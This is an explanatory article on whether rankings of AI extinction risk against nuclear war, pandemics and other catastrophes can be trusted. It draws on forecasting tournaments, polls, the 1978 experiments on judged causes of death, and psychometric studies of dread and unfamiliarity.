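# How reliable are rankings of AI risk against other catastrophes?

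## What it means to rank AI risk against other catastrophes

A ranking of catastrophic risks orders possible disasters by how likely they are to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so most of these rankings rest on judgement. Pollsters, researchers or organisers of forecasting tournaments ask people for their views and combine the answers.

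In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll that let American adults pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 16% picked AI, whereas specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament had put AI first. Some of that gap may reflect what the two groups know, and some may come from the questions they were asked. The poll offered a list and set no date, while the tournament asked for a probability of extinction by 2100. The poll therefore doesn't show how probable people who picked nuclear war think it is, or how far behind they would place AI.

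### Order, ratio and level

A ranking can include claims about order (which risk is larger), ratio (how many times larger it is) and level (how probable each risk is). *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) similarly distinguishes ordinal scales, which record only that one thing exceeds another, from ratio scales, on which one thing can meaningfully be called five times another.

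Suppose a town faces three hazards over the next century, and two panels estimate the chance that each will destroy the town centre.

| Hazard | True chance | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Fire | 1% | 20% | 35% |
| Earthquake | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |

Both panels rank the risks in the right order. Panel A also gets the ratios right, rating a flood twice as likely as a fire and twenty times as likely as an earthquake, but all its probabilities are twenty times too high. Panel B rates a flood only a third more likely than an earthquake, when it is actually twenty times as likely.

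How much this matters depends on the decision. If the town can afford only one project and wants to start with the most likely hazard, it can use either panel. To divide a budget in proportion to the risks, it needs Panel A. Neither panel helps it decide whether to build a flood wall at all. If the wall costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth $40 million when the chance of flood is 40%, but only $2 million when the chance is 2%. A panel could also be close on both levels but wrong about the order, for example if it put flood at 1.4% and fire at 1.5%.

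### The events and the people who judge them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Including loss of potential tends to move AI up relative to asteroids, because an asteroid does its damage by killing people, whereas some surveys on AI also cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether the definition should depend on lost potential or on a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

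The 2022 tournament used narrower terms that a future observer could check. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is more than 800 million people. Karger and his co-authors imagine a war in the 2030s that kills 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Such a war would not meet this definition of catastrophe. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. The tournament's superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe, but AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction.

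Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, says there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI or to long-range forecasts. Domain experts are specialists in one of the risks being judged. The tournament's domain-expert figure for AI is the median among AI specialists, and the figure for nuclear war comes from nuclear specialists, so comparing the two figures means comparing answers from different professions.

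A ranking is weaker when its AI figure comes from one group and its nuclear figure from another, because some people give higher estimates than others in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher figures for AI also gave higher figures, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological risks. If some people give high figures for every risk, their own ranking of the risks stays the same. But when the figures come from different groups, a difference in how high each group tends to answer can affect the ranking.

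Even careful readers of these numbers confuse the order of the risks with the ratios between them. Hadshar writes that the philosopher Toby Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between extinction risks from AI, nuclear war and natural causes, though not on their absolute size. The figures in the same post show that the two sources share the order but not the ratios involving AI. Ord's 10% for AI is a hundred times his 0.1% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about five times their 0.074%. Ord's figures also cover existential catastrophe in general and run to 2120.

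### What the numbers mean

The most familiar way to read a probability is as a frequency. A fair die, for example, shows a three in about one-sixth of a long run of throws. A few extinction risks can be estimated in a similar way. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, describes how Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for asteroids is 1 in a million, about 300 times higher, but both numbers are far below his estimates for climate change and AI.

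There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, as craters allow for asteroid impacts. A figure such as 3% therefore expresses a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that the event will happen. Bostrom uses probability in this sense in an earlier paper, *Existential risks*, where it means the "best current subjective estimate". Bets usually give such figures a concrete meaning. Someone who holds a 10% belief that an event will happen should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

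The data scientist's article suggests treating degrees of belief as relative ranks rather than taking the specific numbers directly. That discards too much information. A person who says 10% is claiming more than "likelier than an asteroid", and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the number as well as the rank. The article's distinction between calibration and discrimination is sounder. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 1 in 6 chance happen about one time in six, and discriminates well if the likelier events get the higher numbers. Panel A discriminates well between the town's hazards but is badly calibrated.

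Researchers usually summarise a group's estimates by the median, the value with half the estimates above it and half below. A few extreme answers barely change the median but can change the average a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. The median estimate was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

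However, a published table of medians may show an order that most of the group would reject. Suppose three people put risk A at 1%, 5% and 9%, and risk B at 2%, 6% and 0.1%, respectively. The median is 5% for A and 2% for B, although two of the three people think B is more likely.

### Testing a ranking when the event has never happened

A ranking is reliable if repeated or varied measurement gives the same answer, and valid if that answer is right. A kitchen scale that always adds 50 grams is reliable. Its weights and the ratios between them are wrong, but it still sorts parcels correctly from light to heavy. For risks to all of humanity, validity could be tested directly only if the catastrophe happened. Most of the available tests check reliability, and they are better at exposing a bad ranking than at confirming a good one, because at least one order must be wrong if two versions of a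 question produce opposite orders, but both may still be wrong if the orders match.

One check on a ranking is whether different groups agree. Karger and his co-authors propose a refinement called reciprocal scoring, in which researchers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. Researchers can score these predictions within days, even for a question about the year 2100. Karger and his co-authors hope that forecasters who expect the other team to think hard about the question will do best by thinking hard about it too. They concede that agreement between teams may only reflect shared misconceptions. This is more likely when the teams have read the same books or spent years talking to one another.

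Researchers can also vary the form of the question, asking for a percentage, odds of "1 in X", a rating of the danger from low to high, or a choice from a list. A settled belief should stay the same across these forms. Very small probabilities are the hardest case. Karger and his co-authors cite long-standing evidence that people give too much weight to a tiny chance when a question draws attention to it, and too little or none when it doesn't.

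A further check is whether a person's estimates are logically coherent. The chance of a war in the next three years cannot be lower than the chance of one in the first year, and the chance of a war somewhere cannot be lower than the chance of one in a particular region. Likewise, a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely as one that kills everybody. If a risk is a steady 1% per decade, the chance of escaping it for a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%, so the risk over the century is about 9.6%. Someone who answers 1% for both the decade and the century has implied that the danger ends after ten years, which few people mean. Answers can pass every check of this kind, as Panel A's would, and still be badly wrong.

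The remaining test comes closest to measuring validity. Forecasters answer questions that resolve within a few years, and researchers check whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about the distant risks. Short-term questions that bear on extinction are hard to find. Karger and his co-authors give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but is too improbable to teach forecasters much. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far likelier but would barely change that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant correlation between accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The tournament's peer-reviewed report, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025),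 notes that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Where the camps make similar short-range forecasts, the outcomes will provide little evidence about which camp is more accurate.

These tests largely check for two errors of judgement, anchoring and scale insensitivity. Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. Someone who has just written 5% for nuclear war is likely to give an estimate for AI closer to 5% than they otherwise would. Anchoring on a shared number draws estimates together, so it can shrink the ratios between risks even if their order stays the same. Scale insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer when the number of deaths, the time span or the size of the probability changes greatly. Respondents who seem to rank causes of extinction may therefore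 be ranking causes of catastrophe more broadly.

### Who uses such rankings

Different users need different parts of a ranking. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, puts AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list of pressing problems. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, it explains that the list also reflects how neglected each problem is, so a high place does not depend on probability alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against its dangers, which requires probabilities and not just a correct order. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while granting that they may be wrong.

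The best-known comparison of AI with other catastrophes is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It contains no numbers. It names nuclear war and pandemics as examples of "societal-scale risks", and calls for the world to give reducing the danger of extinction from AI a place beside them as a global priority. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

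The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself by describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. The statement places AI on the same list of priorities as pandemics and nuclear war, but does not compare how large or how probable the risks are.

Pollsters have since turned the sentence into a survey question. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of 89 people surveyed before a Harvard talk on AI extinction in March 2026. These percentages measure support for including AI on the list. People can agree with the sentence whether they think nuclear war is a hundred times likelier than extinction by AI or the reverse.

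## Experiments of 1978 on comparing known causes of death

Researchers can directly test how well people rank dangers for which good statistics exist. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues did this with 41 causes of death in the United States in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). The list included smallpox, which had killed no American since 1949; vitamin poisoning, which killed about one a year; heart disease, which killed about 738,000 a year; and all diseases combined.

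### Choosing the deadlier of two causes

In the first experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, judged 106 pairs of causes. The researchers chose the League to represent the town's best-informed citizens. For each pair, participants imagined a random American and marked which cause was more likely to kill that person in the next year. They then wrote down how many times more likely it was. The answer sheet included a scale from 1 to 1,000,000 to show the kinds of numbers they might use.

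Students chose the right cause 71.3% of the time and League members 76.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the two death tolls were. The table below averages the published results over pairs with similar true ratios. It leaves out the five pairs that included smallpox, because smallpox had a death toll of zero and so no ratio could be calculated.

| True ratio between the two tolls | Students' average score | League members' average score | Pairs that most students got right |
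|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 50% | 51% | 8 of 22 |
| 1.9 to 2.4 | 58% | 65% | 8 of 11 |
| 4.8 to 11 | 74% | 82% | 20 of 20 |
| 15 to 105 | 79% | 85% | 28 of 31 |
| 920 to 1,100 | 86% | 91% | 7 of 7 |
| Over 8,000 | 95% | 98% | 10 of 10 |

Rankings of catastrophic risks usually pool many people's answers, so the last column is the closest comparison. When one cause killed at least about five times as many people as the other, the majority of students nearly always picked the deadlier one. When the ratio was below 1.7, the majority was wrong more often than right. Pooling cancels errors that differ from person to person, but these students shared many of their errors. For example, 80% of them thought accidents killed more people than strokes, when strokes killed 85% more than all accidents combined.

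The students did much worse on the ratios than on the order. Lichtenstein and colleagues averaged the ratios with the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few huge answers. Asthma killed about 920 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but the students' average answer was 1.5. Motor vehicle accidents killed only 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356. The median student was off by a factor of 22.5, and the median League member by 17.6.

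One also cannot infer the true ratio from a judged one. In eleven pairs, the students' average answer correctly identified the more common cause of death and put the ratio between 4 and 6, but the true ratios ranged from 1.2 to 53. In two other pairs, they judged the less common cause to be about 5 times as common as the other, for example by rating homicide above suicide. The superforecasters' figures for extinction from AI and from nuclear war in the 2022 tournament also differed by a factor of about five. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than these students had, but the experiment is still a reason to treat a judged ratio of that size as very rough.

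The wrong answers were coherent, however. On average, students judged accidents to be 26.3 times as deadly as strokes, and strokes 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema, a lung disease. Together these ratios imply that accidents are 276 times as deadly as emphysema, and when students compared the two directly, their average was 269. League members also made nearly the same mistakes as students. After the researchers allowed for the general tendency to underestimate large ratios, the correlation between the two groups' errors on particular pairs was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The students would have passed two of the checks that researchers apply to extinction estimates, coherence and agreement with another group, even though they wrongly believed that accidents killed more people than strokes.

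### Estimating yearly deaths

A wrong ratio doesn't show which of the two causes people misjudged. The researchers therefore recruited 74 other people through an advertisement in the campus newspaper and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. Each person got one roughly correct figure as a guide. Forty were told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and 34 were told that electrocution killed 1,000. They then estimated the deaths from the other 40 causes on a single sheet, and could change their answers until the whole set looked consistent. The researchers dropped four people who gave extreme answers, which left groups of 39 and 31.

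| Cause | True deaths per year | Estimate by the group told 50,000 (motor accidents) | Estimate by the group told 1,000 (electrocution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Lung cancer | 75,850 | 9,723 | 9,806 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
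| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

Both groups' estimates covered a much narrower range than the true figures, a pattern called compression. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Disease as a whole killed more than 800,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates imply a ratio of 213 and the second group's a ratio of 1,110. Smallpox killed no one, but one group estimated 88 deaths a year and the other 37.

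One possible explanation is that people avoid writing very large numbers. To test this, Lichtenstein and colleagues had other students compare how often words appear in print and how many Americans work in various occupations. For words, the judged ratios rose in step with the true ones, which went as high as 6,126. For occupations, they rose a little too slowly. For causes of death, a tenfold rise in the true ratio raised the students' judged ratio less than fourfold. So people will use large numbers when they know the subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from exposure, since people read many words every day but encounter few deaths. But they also point out that the word and occupation tasks happened to open with pairs that people judged very unequal, while the first pair of causes of death seemed fairly close in frequency. Those first answers may have set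 the scale for the rest.

### How the starting figure changed the answers

Both starting figures were close to the truth, so a person who knew the death tolls would have given the same estimates in either group. But the group that started from 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its estimate for the typical cause was about twice the other group's, although its starting figure was fifty times as large.

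The gap was widest for rare causes. Estimates for botulism, fireworks and vitamin poisoning were four to five times higher in the group with the larger starting figure, while the groups differed by less than 10% on lung cancer and on cancer as a whole. The starting figure therefore affected the ratios between risks, such as disease and botulism, as well as their levels.

The two groups ranked the causes of death in almost the same order, and their average estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The exceptions were causes that people thought killed similar numbers. The group with the larger figure put strokes slightly above lung cancer, while the other group put lung cancer well above strokes. The groups also disagreed about whether accidents or disease killed more people, although disease killed 15 times as many.

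Lichtenstein and colleagues call this their clearest evidence of anchoring, and suggest that people adjust too little from their starting point. But every group was given a starting figure, so it is unclear whether the large number raised estimates or the small one lowered them. The two figures also described different causes of death, which may have led people to make different comparisons.

People can also anchor on their own earlier estimates. Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, found that giving people one survey after another can produce an anchoring effect. An earlier working paper by Armantier describes how people who estimated deaths in two populations anchored their second answers on their first.

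Armantier was responding to a dispute over the 1978 results. Andersson recounts that Benjamin and Dougan re-examined the original data and, after allowing for age, could not rule out that people's perceptions were unbiased. They suggested that people judge risks to their own age group more accurately, and a follow-up study seemed to support this. Armantier attributed some of that study's results to anchoring, and found that people overestimated rare risks and underestimated common ones for their own age group too. However, people's answers about their own age group agreed more closely with one another and were closer to the correct order.

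### Vivid causes and the news

Compression doesn't account for all the errors. Asthma killed nine times as many people as floods, yet both groups thought floods killed more. Given how common each cause really was, people's estimates were too high for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer, and too low for diabetes, strokes, tuberculosis and asthma. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained this with the availability heuristic, proposed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which says that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Dramatic deaths would then raise people's estimates more than quiet ones. Lightning doesn't fit this explanation well, because people underestimated how often it kills.

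The researchers suspected that newspapers supplied many of the examples. They counted the deaths reported in 184 days of Eugene's daily newspaper from 1975. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. People tended to overestimate the causes with more reported deaths, with a correlation of a little under 0.6.

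Explaining to people why they misjudge causes of death didn't help. In one test, the researchers showed participants the earlier average answers for 19 badly misjudged pairs of causes, told them that all of these answers were seriously wrong, and asked for better ones. Some participants also read an account of how publicity and memorable cases distort such judgements. On average, 53.8% of their answers were closer to the truth than the earlier averages, compared with 52.4% among participants who hadn't read it.

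News coverage is still far out of proportion to deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 from 15 causes with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism took up more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year.

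### Later doubts about bias and the media

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the paired comparisons with 45 students in Berlin, using German death statistics. The students got 71.2% right, almost the same score as the American students three decades earlier. Half of them could earn more by answering accurately, but this made no difference to their scores.

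Hertwig and colleagues then tested several accounts of how people make these choices. The number of times German newspapers mentioned each cause predicted the students' choices fairly poorly. The number of deaths from each cause that a separate group could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted the choices better. Relying on such memories is a form of availability, but it mostly helps, because the recalled deaths tracked the true tolls well. The true tolls, moved slightly towards the average of the list, predicted the choices as well as the recalled deaths did. The students may therefore have had a roughly correct sense of the tolls, with some random error.

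Random error could also explain much of the compression. Students who come top in one exam usually do a little less well in the next, and those at the bottom a little better, because luck played some part in the first result. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and it appears whenever two sets of numbers match imperfectly. When causes are sorted by their true tolls, people seem to overestimate the rare ones. When Hertwig and colleagues started from the estimates and worked out which true tolls went with them, the pattern reversed, and people seemed to underestimate the causes they thought were rare. The two patterns were not exactly symmetrical, so random error may not explain all of the compression.

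Whatever the reason, people underestimate large ratios between the frequencies of different causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought a statistical correction might be the best remedy for this compression. Such a correction requires comparing estimates with known figures, which don't exist for human extinction.

The evidence for the media explanation is weaker. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) re-examined the 1978 data along with German and Swiss data that included both estimates of deaths and a measure of media coverage. Pachur classed the causes as dramatic or undramatic based on the original researchers' remarks, and also had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each one was. The media gave dramatic causes more than their share of attention in all three countries, but people reliably ranked those causes too high only in the 1978 data. Deaths in people's own social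 circles predicted their estimates in all three countries.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", suggests. Pachur compared only the order of the causes, so the analysis would miss a dramatic cause whose toll people exaggerated without changing its rank. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, which had no measure of media coverage, the combined result became inconclusive, and the drama ratings had a small effect in the direction Lichtenstein and colleagues had predicted. Even so, the familiar claim that news coverage distorts estimates of death tolls is based largely on one American study from the 1970s.

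Coverage may influence people's worry more than their estimates. Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. Worried people may also seek out crime news, so the survey can't show which came first. Polls about how concerned people are about AI or nuclear war may therefore measure something different from polls about how likely people think a catastrophe is.

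### From known causes to unprecedented ones

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same errors, perhaps in a stronger form, affect judgements about hazards that lack adequate statistics, but they did not test this. Their examples were nuclear waste disposal and recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources.

Anchoring probably carries over to estimates of extinction risk. The starting figure had the most effect on rare causes of death, which people knew little about, and they know even less about the chance of extinction. If compression comes from random error, it probably carries over too, because people usually make larger errors on subjects they know less about. A ranking of extinction risks could then have roughly the right order and still greatly understate the gaps between the largest and smallest risks.

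The participants' success in ranking causes of death is harder to extend to AI risk. They had met or read about the causes they were judging, and the deaths they knew of were a fairly good guide to the national figures. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can judge its likelihood from deaths they know of. Pachur's more reassuring result has the same limit, since people may have been able to discount the news only because they had better evidence from their own lives. For a catastrophe caused by AI, people have to rely on news, fiction and argument.

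The experiments also can't show whether people overestimate the risk of extinction from AI. Lichtenstein and colleagues knew how many people botulism killed, so they could tell that people overestimated it. The true risk from AI is unknown, and a person who puts it at 5% is overestimating it if the true chance is 0.1% and underestimating it if the true chance is 20%. Even in the experiments, the point where people switched from overestimating to underestimating depended on the starting figure. It was about 800 deaths a year in the group told about motor accidents and about 250 in the other.

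## How dread and unfamiliarity shape ratings of hazards, including AI

In the experiments on causes of death, people estimated quantities that have correct answers. Several of the same researchers also studied the looser question of how risky something seems. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters judge 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. This was an early psychometric study of risk. In such studies, people rate many hazards on several qualities, and researchers look for the patterns behind the ratings. This research is relevant to AI because pollsters often ask how risky or worrying AI is without asking for a probability.

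### Nine ratings and two dimensions

In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans and nearly the same instructions (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Some participants judged only the benefits of the 30 items, and others judged only the risk of dying from them, including indirect deaths such as those of coal miners who supply power stations. People judging risk sorted the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The table shows the average answers for three of the items.

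| Quality (meaning of 1 and of 7) | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Immediate death (1) to delayed death (7) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to the people exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
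| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| People are calm about it (1) or dread it (7) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| *Overall risk score* | *64* | *20* | *50* |

Many of these qualities are correlated. In the 2013 data, the hazards people dreaded also tended to be the ones they considered fatal and uncontrollable, with correlations of 0.70 or more. Hazards that seemed unknown to the people exposed also tended to seem new and poorly known to science, with correlations of about 0.85. But dread had little correlation with whether the people exposed seemed to know the risk.

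Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such clusters. Suppose a school gives marks in ten subjects. Pupils who do well in physics usually do well in chemistry and mathematics, and pupils who do well in French usually do well in Spanish and German. Two numbers per pupil, one for science and one for languages, would roughly reproduce most of the ten marks. Factor analysis calculates these numbers from the correlations alone, and the researchers choose what to call them.

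Fischhoff and his co-authors found that two scores could summarise the nine ratings of each hazard. Hazards scored high on the first, which they called "dread risk", if they could kill many people at once, were almost certain to be fatal and frightened people on a gut level. Hazards scored high on the second, "unknown risk" or unfamiliarity, if they were new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The make-up of the two dimensions shifted somewhat in later work. For example, several studies, including Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, also counted lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits towards dread.

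Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people ranked 30 risks in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, although many of the actual dangers had changed in between. The ratios between the scores were not stable. People in both studies could write any number above 10, and the riskiest item averaged 250 in 1978 but 77 in 2013. The top item in 2013 was handguns, which scored about four and a half times as high as food colouring.

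### Nuclear power and the experts

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared the League members with students, the Active Club (a club of business and professional people) and 15 professional risk assessors. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts ranked it 20th, according to Slovic's 1987 article. They also rated police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the other groups did, and surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

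The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to be using "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from how much they dreaded each hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

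The death figures for handguns and commercial aviation came from counts of known victims, but those for nuclear power came from uncertain calculations about processes that nobody fully understood. The match between the experts' low rating of nuclear power and the technical estimate was therefore partly agreement between two groups of specialists.

The number of deaths lay people expect in a disastrous year explains much of their alarm about nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the next year. That figure leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the comparison is not quite fair. Slovic and his co-authors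 concluded that the potential for disaster could account for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's rated risk and its yearly deaths. That potential explained little about the ratings of the other hazards, few of which could cause a disaster.

### Where AI falls

AI ranked near the bottom in the largest survey that listed it alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, even though a catastrophe caused by AI would, in theory, have nearly every quality that raised the ratings of nuclear power. It would be involuntary, new, poorly understood, beyond the control of any one person and deadly to large numbers of people at once.

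In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) asked 3,000 Americans to compare risks two at a time, and used their choices to rank 100 risks on nine measures. The survey took place several years before the release of ChatGPT. The table shows some of the rankings, where 1 is the highest.

| Risk | Priority for government | Deaths caused | Potential for disaster | Government's responsibility | Worry |
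|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 82 | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| Climate change | 38 | 89 | 61 | 28 | 46 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Asteroid collision | 97 | 99 | 85 | 83 | 95 |

Respondents put both nuclear war and AI among the five risks that killed the fewest people, yet they ranked nuclear war 67 places above AI as a priority, so deaths so far can't explain the difference. Unfamiliarity can't either, since respondents were also unworried by nanotechnology (97th) and experiments in high-energy physics (98th). People can apparently find a hazard unfamiliar without being alarmed by it, provided they don't also dread it.

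AI's position on the list is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, AI is a technology listed alongside catastrophes such as nuclear war, and many respondents in those years may have pictured a chess program or a voice assistant. Second, heart disease, which kills people one at a time, ranked highest for disaster potential, so that measure differs from the 1978 question about killing many people at once.

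*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) included AI in a far longer list of 1,004 risks, the Basel Risk Norms. About 1,500 people scored how risky or safe the items were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine traditional qualities. Data collection ended in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The main dimension in the ratings, made up largely of dread and deadliness, had a correlation of 0.82 with the risk scores. The second dimension explained barely more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and did not match the old idea of unfamiliarity. Newness and being unknown were tied at least as closely to the main dimension as to the second.

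The two-dimensional map therefore depends partly on which hazards are on it. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reached a similar conclusion from American data on COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, in which the nine ratings did not always group into dread and unfamiliarity. Calling AI "high on both" places it on a map that changes when researchers add hazards.

Opinion about AI has changed since those surveys. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, tracked forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Forecasters estimated how likely AI was to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Their combined forecast mostly stayed between 20% and 30% until September 2022, and between 30% and 50% after that. By July 2023 it was 41% for AI, versus 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate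 change and 3% for nanotechnology. These figures add up to 109%, which is possible only if some catastrophes have more than one of these causes. Different numbers of forecasters answered each question, and nobody had to make the answers consistent with each other.

Metaculus forecasters became more worried about AI in the months when millions of people first used ChatGPT. This is some evidence against the common prediction that unfamiliar technologies stop seeming like new and unknown risks as people get used to them. *AGI imagined* (2026) makes this prediction about AI, arguing that it will come to seem like ordinary infrastructure. The rise in worry doesn't refute the prediction, because forecasters are not typical members of the public and may have been responding to evidence that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. But it suggests that using a technology can make its dangers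 easier to imagine before it makes them seem ordinary.

AI's position also depends on which danger people have in mind. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how American voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Both groups thought existential scenarios such as the collapse of civilisation were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more serious. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about present harms such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. A single rating for "AI" combines these dangers without showing how much each contributed.

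None of these studies compares extinction by AI with extinction by nuclear war or a pandemic on the full set of psychometric scales. The Oregon research institute ORI is running a project that could do so, using national surveys and experiments to study public views of supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, AI and bioweapons. ORI's *The End of the World* describes the project as the first systematic study of the subject. The project began in May 2025 and runs until April 2028.

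### Averages, chosen hazards and short scales

Psychometric results are usually averages over many people, and a very stable average can hide a lot of disagreement. The average risk scores in the Basel data are almost perfectly reliable, at 0.995 out of 1, because there were so many raters. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how much individuals agreed about the order of the risks, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They found agreement of 0.37, down from 0.50 among the League members of 1978, who had more in common with one another.

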